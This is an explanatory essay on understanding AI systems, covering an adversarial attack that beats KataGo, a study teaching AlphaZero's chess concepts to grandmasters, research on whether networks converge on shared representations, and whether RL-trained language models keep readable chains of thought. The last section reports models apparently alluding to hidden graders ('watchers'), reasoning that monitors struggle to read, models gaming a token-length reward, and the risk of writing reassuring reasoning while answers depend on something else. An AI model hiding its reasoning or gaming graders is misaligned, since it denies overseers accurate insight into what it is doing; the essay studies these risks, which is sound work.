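KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, plays far better than any human, but it can lose to a program that is bad at Go in general. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo was using enough search to be superhuman. It won by letting KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe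 until it was too late to save it.

People could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, and said that a human would find the danger quite easy to spot. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence, including further training against the attack and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

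Go players learn early to judge whether a group of stones is safe. KataGo's judgement must agree with theirs in nearly every ordinary game, or it could not play so well. A probe trained on ordinary games to detect "this group is safe" would probably have scored highly, and researchers might have concluded that KataGo had the human concept. The ring shows that KataGo had something else, which matched the human concept in almost every position anyone had examined.

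KataGo is also harder to predict than its strength suggests. Millions of games supported the forecast that it would beat an amateur, but an amateur who knew where to attack beat it. If a system is trained only on problems, its success is evidence of how well it handles the kinds of problem it has encountered, and it may handle a rare kind worse than a beginner would.

### Searching AlphaZero for concepts that people lack

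All the probes described so far began with a human idea. In work first released in 2023, Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that chess players did not already have, and teach them to people. They think a machine can be better than us because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with familiar knowledge, or because it has knowledge that we lack. They looked for the last two.

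They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and to find candidates without naming them in advance, they used the records of its search. When AlphaZero considers a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others that scored worse. The researchers looked for a direction v along which the positions in the chosen line always score at least as high as the corresponding positions in a rejected line:

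$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising the total size of the entries in v pushes most of them to zero, so each concept involves only a small part of the network. An all-zero v would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice one has to require some minimum gap. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

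Suppose a network has only three activations. They are 5, 2 and 1 at the end of the chosen line and 3, 4 and 1 at the end of a rejected one. The first activation is higher for the chosen line and the second is lower, so either difference could explain the choice. If another rejected line ends with 4, 1 and 1, only the higher first activation distinguishes the chosen line from both. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, so a few comparisons leave an enormous number of possible directions. The researchers therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points.

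Even so, many of the directions they found were useless because they represented ideas that players already know or fitted only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The team then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught to another version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected positions where it seemed to explain AlphaZero's choice of move. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, and for comparison trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned faster from the concept's positions, and brief training on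 a small set of them could improve it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This training also improved its performance on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what it learned was probably good chess in general.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and kept those that were easy to teach, at least to another network of the same kind. The percentage does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many of the discarded directions were never real or new ideas.

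The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and compared the activations. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and human games along 7,857. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set's main directions, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 both.

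The novelty test measures what happens in games, not what grandmasters know, so an idea that players understood well but seldom had the chance to use could still count as new. It was therefore important to try the concepts on people.

### The four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts that no other player was given. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations but no explanation in words. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

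| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 (44%) better than 7 out of 15. The researchers say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which apparently counts the studied ones twice.

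One puzzle shows the kind of concept the players were asked to learn. White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero puts it on g5, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all. This apparent waste of time helps White a few moves later, when White can give up the queen, worth about nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth about six together. White then has the better position because the pawn on h6 has weakened the defence of Black's king, and without that pawn move White would be lost.

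Each step of this plan makes sense to a chess player once someone has pointed it out, but it is harder to say what the plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. In one, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare an odd pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as improving the pieces and exploiting weaknesses for a long-term purpose, and admit that this may not capture it. They also compared it with concepts that already have names and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. This resembles the bridging that Cappelen and Dever propose, where familiar concepts stand in for part of an unfamiliar one. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, so people may be able to use part of a concept before anyone can state it.

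The numbers are small enough for luck to matter a good deal. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those counts, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of an improvement, but much weaker. The researchers also used different puzzles before and after. They assigned them at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

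A larger doubt is whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they might simply have started looking for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect world-class players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group of grandmasters could have settled the question by studying equally surprising solutions unrelated to the tested concepts, then taking the same final test. The article describes no such group, although the student networks had a roughly similar comparison.

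Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero also has a drawback. A grandmaster got no credit for finding a different good move and full credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for a bad reason, although it is reasonable to treat a much stronger player's move as the right answer. The players wrote down their thoughts, and the published comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One player correctly explained what a queen move prevented and protected, and called the pawn advance it prepared "not natural".

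The study, which the researchers call a proof of concept, therefore gives modest evidence that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples. It does not show how many they could learn this way, because the researchers searched only for concepts that a single direction could represent and kept only those that another network could learn.

### What Go professionals learned

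Go provides a much larger sample, though not from a designed experiment. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made significantly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had recorded in the same situation before. These tended to be better than earlier new moves.

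The timing suggests that people learned from the machines, and the paper suggests that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition. But all professionals gained access to such programs over roughly the same few years, so there is no comparison group of similar players without them. The program used to judge the quality of play was also of the same kind as those the professionals used, so their measured quality would have risen even if they had merely copied the programs' moves without understanding them.

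A player can get quite far in the opening by copying a program's moves, because the same positions recur and can be memorised. Copying helps less in positions nobody has seen, because the player then has to know what the copied moves were for. Someone who memorises a program's first 20 moves and then plays as badly as before has learned very little from the program. An increase in good new moves is therefore a better sign of understanding than an increase in good moves generally. It does not rule out copying, though, since a move that is new in the records of human games may be one the player found on a computer before the game.

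The grandmaster study is better in this respect because its final puzzles were new, so remembering moves would not have helped. But a player can also carry a rule of thumb into new positions, such as "provoke a pawn move before developing the bishop", without knowing when it applies. One could test for this by changing the bishop puzzle so that the queen sacrifice no longer works. A player who had learned only the rule would still put the bishop on g5, while one who understood the plan would develop it to e3 straight away. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, in which players would try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replied. A grandmaster could then find out what was wrong with the natural move, which a list of AlphaZero's preferred continuations may not show.

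## Whether separately trained networks, and brains, represent the world alike

Earlier versions of AlphaZero were the first to learn its concepts, so their success was not very surprising. It would be more encouraging if systems with different designs and training represented the world in the same way, because a human brain might then do so too. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts something like this. Researchers have found some agreement between systems, though less than early reports suggested, and almost all the systems they compared had learned from text or photographs that people produced.

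### Comparing networks whose units do not match

The twelfth activation in one network has no particular connection with the twelfth in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of activations. Researchers therefore give both networks the same items, treat each network's activations for an item as a point in space, and compare the distances between points to see whether both networks place the same items near one another. Rotating all the points in a space would change their coordinates but not the distances between them.

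Here are the distances that two imaginary networks give for three items:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 4 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf and car | 5.5 | 6 |

In both networks, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf, and the dog is nearest to both the wolf and the car. A common score is the average share of neighbours that two networks agree on,

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

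where n is the number of items and N(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i. With one neighbour each, A and B agree on three out of three and score 1. But in network A the car is five times as far from the dog as the wolf is, and in network B it is only 1.25 times as far. The score leaves distances unconstrained, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. Stricter measures use the numbers themselves. One of the most popular, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

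Each of these scores should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. With three items, a network that picked neighbours at random would agree with another network half the time, but with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, chance agreement is only about 0.01.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner might infer the objects from either.

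They offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The best such network makes the similarity of items a and b equal, up to a constant, to

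$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as chance predicts. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would both learn this ratio, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data isn't like this. The proof also covers only networks that learn which things occur together, and a system rewarded for winning a game may not need to learn that.

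The first experiment compared 78 vision networks, and those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The next compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision network also represented as similar.

The match was still poor, scoring only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per item, the two models shared 1.6 on average, where chance would give 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects major differences. They had tried CKA first, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They preferred to count neighbours because the exact similarity between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill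 Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but a result that depends on the choice of measure needs checking with other measures.

### What survived later tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, if a network has many activations and the test has few items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated data. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. A model with 24 layers and one with 40 have 960 pairs of layers between them, so one pair may match well by chance.

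To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, measured how high the best score could get by chance, and rescaled the real score accordingly. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's skill from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

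In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores distances and CKA is a global one that uses them. To compare overall layout without comparing distances, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network. In the toy example, both networks link the dog to the wolf and the dog to the car, so they agree perfectly. In real models, agreement on these links also rose with the models' capacity after correction, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the link lengths to match more closely.

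In the most damaging test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and a language model, using larger and larger collections. Agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still above chance. The small collection had hidden most of the disagreement. If a collection contains only one other car, that car will be a close match in both models. With millions of items, the closest match in the vision network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

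Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop for pictures and text was not just an effect of the measure. Agreement between pictures and text also held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection. The models therefore seem to share broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Contrary to the original trend, recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer match vision networks more closely.

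Networks can represent inputs very similarly even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Part of the similarity must come from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The paper suggests that language models converge in how they represent inputs but diverge in how they reason about them. If so, similarity scores could make a model's reasoning seem more familiar than it is.

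### Translating without a dictionary

A shared layout could let us translate between systems without being told what any of their activations stand for. Suppose someone removes the labels from network B in the toy example. One of its items is the nearest neighbour of both others, one is the nearest neighbour of only one other, and one is the nearest neighbour of neither. In network A, those descriptions fit the dog, the wolf and the car, respectively, so we can restore B's labels.

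Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with real models. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text, and embeddings from different models are not directly comparable. The researchers trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text appearing in both sets. They trained it to produce embeddings that were hard to distinguish from real ones, to return an embedding almost unchanged after translating it there and back, and to preserve the relations between embeddings.

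The researchers tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new texts from the same collection of questions and encyclopaedia answers. Depending on the models, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any other in the batch 82% to 100% of the time, even though the translator never saw a matching pair. However, they kept only the best of several training runs, because many runs fail.

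The results were much worse for medical records, which differ from the training texts. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% when the two embedding models came from different pretrained networks. Even 1% is far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts, but it is too low for reading a patient's record. A translator for an unfamiliar AI might likewise work well on ordinary material and fail on the unusual cases that people most need to understand. All these models had also learned from human writing, so the experiment is closer to translating between two human languages than to deciphering an alien one.

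### Networks and human brains

Researchers can use the same approach to compare a network with a brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions, or independent directions of variation in activations, from vision networks with different starting weights, designs and tasks. They measured how well they could predict each dimension from other networks' activations and, separately, from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

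Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. The few that appeared in nearly all the networks were also the most brain-like. For the trained networks, the correlation between a dimension's similarity to other networks and its similarity to the brain was between 0.61 and 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 once Chen and Bonner allowed for how prominent each dimension was in its network. Networks with random weights also shared dimensions, but these were much less like the brain's.

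Some of the networks had learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to detect how an image had been rotated, so nobody had taught them human categories. Yet the most widely shared dimensions in the late layers grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. This is good evidence that a network can learn familiar categories without labels.

Chen and Bonner also found that reducing each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions did not make it noticeably less similar to the brain on a standard measure. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people's brains share far more dimensions than that, and that methods limited to the most prominent ones miss most of the information. A network could therefore score well on the standard measure and still lack much of what two people's brains have in common.

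### The same photographs and the same language

Agreement depends on which systems one compares. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all represent that count, although it would be useless almost everywhere else. People photograph faces, meals and dogs far more often than blank walls, so networks that learn from photographs also learn what people find worth photographing. Wikipedia's pictures and captions share this bias, because people chose the pictures and described what mattered to them.

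Chen and Bonner call this a "shared visual diet". In a preliminary test, they compared networks trained on different kinds of photographs, including faces, places and single objects. The networks still shared some dimensions, and those were again the most brain-like. This suggests that the agreement does not depend on one set of pictures, although people took all the photographs.

Models of molecules, materials and proteins make it easier to separate the influence of the world from that of people's descriptions of it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that these models' representations became more alike as the models improved, even when their input data took different forms. People chose which molecules to include, but not how atoms behave. This is some of the best evidence that the world itself can lead networks to similar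 representations. However, these models learned from data rather than from reward.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated tasks such as pushing an object or handling a rope. Several networks became more alike as they learned to predict the same environment. One, which received its images through an older type of vision network, remained different. All of them relied on vision networks already trained on ordinary images, so even here the learning did not start from nothing.

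### Agents that learned without human examples

Few studies compare the representations of agents trained by RL alone, although these agents are the most relevant to what problem-solving produces. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis does not clearly apply to them, because it concerns systems that are good at many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts "detached from reality", and AlphaZero is extremely specialized. They also suggest that AI researchers' preference for human-like systems could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

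*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) directly compared two networks trained to find a goal in a maze that other scientists had used to study mice, and found a clear difference. The networks had the same design apart from their outputs, received the same images, and both learned to solve the maze. One was trained with DQN, which learns how much reward to expect from each action. The other was trained with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action and belongs to the same family as the GRPO method for language models.

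In the maze, the DQN network had similar activations for places that were mirror images of each other relative to the goal, while the PPO network had similar activations for places with the same best move. For example, in a square of four cells with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right cells are mirror images, each one step from the goal, but the best move is right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell. To find out why the networks differed, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network that learned to predict reward, like DQN, but gathered its experience the way PPO does. Its representation resembled DQN's, so the difference probably came from what the networks were learning to compute. The same general pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong.

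These networks are small and their tasks are simple, and harder problems may allow fewer such differences. Still, two systems can learn to reach the same goal in the same world, without human examples, and represent that world differently. AlphaZero learns both to predict results and to choose moves, so it isn't obvious which pattern it would follow.

### The same map with opposite goals

If an unfamiliar system arranged chess positions much as a grandmaster does, we could use the parts we recognised to guess at the rest. But similarity measures compare patterns, and a pattern can fit several meanings. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a state occurs when a network is shown a dog, and sometimes a fox at dusk, it might mean "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support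 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis cannot settle such cases, and that researchers may need to study how a system uses its representations in a task. In the arithmetic networks, for instance, the Clock and the Pizza both put numbers on circles but, according to Zhong and colleagues, used the circles differently.

A system's motives are even harder to infer from its internal map of the world. Imagine two copies of a chess network that forecasts results, each paired with a search procedure that chooses moves. One search looks for the highest forecast and the other for the lowest. The copies have identical activations for every position, so they would score perfectly on every similarity measure, even though one system plays to win and the other to lose. The maze agents were the opposite case, with different maps but the same destination. With a good translation, we might learn that a system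 expects to lose its queen but still not know whether it is trying to.

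## Whether models trained on checkable problems still reason in readable language

A language model writes a chain of thought before it answers, which might show what it is trying to do, whereas a chess network has no way to report whether it is trying to lose its queen. If that chain of thought is both legible and faithful, people could understand the model by reading it, without decoding its activations. But the basic form of RL with verifiable rewards gives no extra reward for writing clearly or for mentioning what the answer depended on.

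All the models discussed here learned to write from human text, and most were also trained on examples of good reasoning before or between rounds of RL. They can therefore show how RL affects a language that a model already has. They are not evidence of how a system trained on problem-solving alone, without any human text, would write, and such a system might not use words at all.

### Two languages in one chain of thought

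R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to RL without training on worked solutions, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this happened because most of the pretraining text was in those two languages. That explanation is plausible. A person who starts a page in English usually finishes it in English, and a model that predicts text learns to do the same. During RL, the model isn't penalized for changing languages if its answer is still right, so the habit of staying in one language can fade.

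The company checked this with a smaller model of 7 billion weights. The model mixed languages more as RL went on. The company then repeated the training with an added reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. With this reward, the model kept to one language throughout training. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. However, the reward doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so nonsense written entirely in the intended language would also earn the full reward.

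RL also made R1-Zero's reasoning sound more human in one respect. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one solution the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its algebra. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it probably included many examples of people correcting themselves. RL seems to have strengthened this habit because it led to right answers.

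The successor, R1, first learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then received the language reward. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. But it did worse on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a set of very hard science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). We can't attribute the lower scores to readability, because R1 was also trained to be generally helpful and differed from R1-Zero in other ways.

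### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, produced text much stranger than a mixture of two languages. One often-quoted fragment of its reasoning is "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Elsewhere it wrote about "watchers", apparently meaning the people or programs that might be checking its work. The garbled wording and the references to watchers seem to have different causes.

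In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of versions of o3 saved at different points during RL, before any safety training. Early in RL the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the task's scenario, such as a hidden grader. The researchers had to do extensive manual reading to find this change in meaning.

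A shift like this may be worse for a reader than gibberish. If a model writes "disclaim disclaim", anyone can see that something is wrong. But suppose a model asked to combine data from several files writes that "the aggregator may reject this". A reader would naturally take the aggregator to be the program that combines the files, when the model might be referring to whatever will score its answer. Davidson's sailor faced the same difficulty when his friend called a ketch a yawl, but he could work out what his friend meant because he could see the boat. The reader of a chain of thought often can't see what a word refers to.

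"Redwood" is a similar case. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, it reported that the model sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as the source of the test. In OpenAI's analysis, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. A reader can learn this broader meaning from enough examples, but someone first has to notice that the word isn't being used in its usual sense.

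The words in the other group, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", are harder to interpret. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than when it took tests designed to reveal scheming. That counts against the idea that they were a code for hiding bad intentions, though they could still have served some other purpose.

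Schoen first believed that RL had caused all of this. He changed his mind after examining versions of o3 from before safety training, which had much less of the extreme repetition. During safety training, OpenAI had trained the model directly on the text of chains of thought, and the repeated strings apparently became common at that stage. The shifts in meaning had already developed during RL. One researcher compared the earlier text to notes typed on a phone in a shorthand, developed over years, that only the writer can read.

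Other researchers doubt that o3 is a good guide to what RL does in general. One critic who has read the reasoning of models from many companies found nothing else as strange, even among models that are more capable than o3 or probably had more RL. In his view, o3 had a poor start or badly tuned training, and later OpenAI models may have picked up its habits by learning from its chains of thought. Schoen replied that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, so its readability is weak evidence of what RL would do without that training. The critic objected that this reply could be used to explain away any readable model. He also pointed out that direct training on o3's reasoning had made it less readable. Both have a point, and the disagreement is hard to settle while companies publish so little about how they train.

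Language mixing has also reappeared in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Its system card reports measurements by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, but also that they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. A bilingual reader could follow most of this text. The percentage measures only the script, so it would not count English words used with a changed meaning.

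### A study of illegible reasoning, and its correction

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Arun Jose tried to measure the problem in models from several companies. He gave 14 models a set of very hard science questions and had another model, GPT-4o, grade how difficult their reasoning was to read. Ordinary prose scored 1, and text that scored above 5 was hard to follow. Ten of the models had learned to reason at length through RL, and all of these except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then gave a clear final answer. R1's average score was 4.30.

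In one of Jose's examples, R1 began reasoning in plain English about a chemistry problem involving a benzene compound. Later it wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", and near the end it was producing fragments of several languages. If this was typical of R1, training for readable reasoning had not worked very well, since R1 was the version that DeepSeek-AI had tried to make readable.

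R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it and charge for access. Another researcher suspected that the company Jose used was running a faulty copy. He reran Jose's code through a different company on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each.

| | Original host | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
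| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. In the rerun, no response scored above 5, and the researcher thought none was meaningfully illegible. On the questions where the original responses had been least readable, with an average score of at least 7, the original copy had answered 78% incorrectly and the other copy 48%. Most of R1's gibberish therefore looks like a symptom of a damaged copy. Nobody has established what was wrong with that copy, and both hosts appeared to have compressed the model's weights equally.

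Jose accepted the criticism, writing that the rerun was convincing, that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence, and that the grader had also given some high scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. However, the rerun covered only R1, so it does not show how readable R1-Zero is.

Jose thinks his results for QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, depend less on the host, though he is not confident of this. In one experiment, he cut off QwQ's reasoning where it started to become illegible and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, which he took as a sign that the illegible text was useful. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and left the model less room to reason, so wrong answers could have increased even if the illegible text was useless.

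In his other, more informative experiment, he had QwQ attempt each question 100 times and checked whether the more legible attempts were more often correct. The result varied by question, and the average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, close to zero. If QwQ had developed a private language that worked better than English for solving problems, its less legible attempts should have succeeded more often. They did not, so making QwQ write legibly would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly. But the illegible text could still have helped it reach answers, because a model might have two ways of reasoning that work equally well, only one of which people can read.

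### Attempts to produce gibberish on purpose

Researchers deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning by using RL on two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Most of the problems were school mathematics. The researchers changed the training in three ways that might push a model away from ordinary English.

They first raised the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At a high enough temperature, usually with an added reward for variety, the smaller model began to scatter words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" through its solutions. Its accuracy stayed level or rose. The same words appeared in separate runs started from different random settings, so something about the original model must have made them more likely. But the steps needed to reach the answer were still there in plain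 language between the stray words, which the model had apparently learned to ignore.

The researchers also tried to make the larger model compress its reasoning by giving it a token budget. The reward was

$$R = C - 0.002\,|n - b|,$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the response in tokens, and b is the budget. With a budget of 50, a correct answer that took 250 tokens would earn 0.6. A correct answer that took 550 tokens would earn 0, the same as a wrong guess of exactly 50 tokens. After about 30,000 problems, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculations and was adjusting its text to come out at 50 tokens. A gentler version of the reward produced responses of about 180 tokens, which were generally readable, but accuracy fell to 47% from a peak of 80%. When the model ran short of space, it lost accuracy instead of inventing a denser language.

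Finally, the researchers rewarded the model for behaving differently from its original version. It often wrote a correct, readable solution and then added a long string of junk, such as hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which was an easy way to be different without getting the answer wrong. When the researchers asked the model what its strange tokens meant, it could not give a sensible explanation.

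These results are reassuring about small models on easy problems, where plain language already works well and there may be little to gain from replacing it. The researchers suggest that a model trained for much longer might learn to use the stray words, since they would already be in its output, and the experiments don't rule this out.

### Easily corrected drift, or a lasting effect of RL

People who think strange text is a minor fault argue that nothing in RL particularly favours it. If readability doesn't affect the reward, a model's style can drift, as R1-Zero's did, but a small extra reward for readability or a few good examples should correct this. Companies also have commercial reasons to want readable reasoning, because they have to debug their models. If this view is right, illegible reasoning should be no more accurate than legible reasoning, and should become rarer with better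 training. Jose's correlation and the small-model experiments are both consistent with it.

Some apparent inventions also turn out to be borrowed from people. A researcher who examined DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training penalised long reasoning, found that it dropped verbs and shortened words as it went on. In a puzzle about animals it wrote "Dg" for "dog", although it reads "dog" as one token and "Dg" as two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and only 89 with the words written out in full. Shorthand saves effort when writing by hand, so the model presumably copied it from people's notes rather than inventing it to save tokens. The same researcher pointed out a Chinese phrase in a model's reasoning that contained a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its sound, so the model probably learned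 it from text they had typed.

The case for a lasting effect rests mainly on the changes of meaning in o3. Schoen claims that meanings will drift by default under outcome rewards, not that models will invent a new language from nothing. Isolated groups of people develop their own ways of speaking even though they have to keep understanding one another, whereas a model's reasoning only has to be useful to the model. The changes could also accumulate if companies train each generation on chains of thought from the one before. On this account, meanings should shift in any sufficiently long run of RL unless developers act to prevent it, and a model might come to rely on the new meanings.

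Correcting the text may also be harder than it sounds. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks clear and well behaved, a model can learn to write reassuring text while its answers still depend on something else. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought (CoT) during the RL of some models, but after investigating, it concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's reviewer largely accepted this conclusion in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern raised by the mistake.

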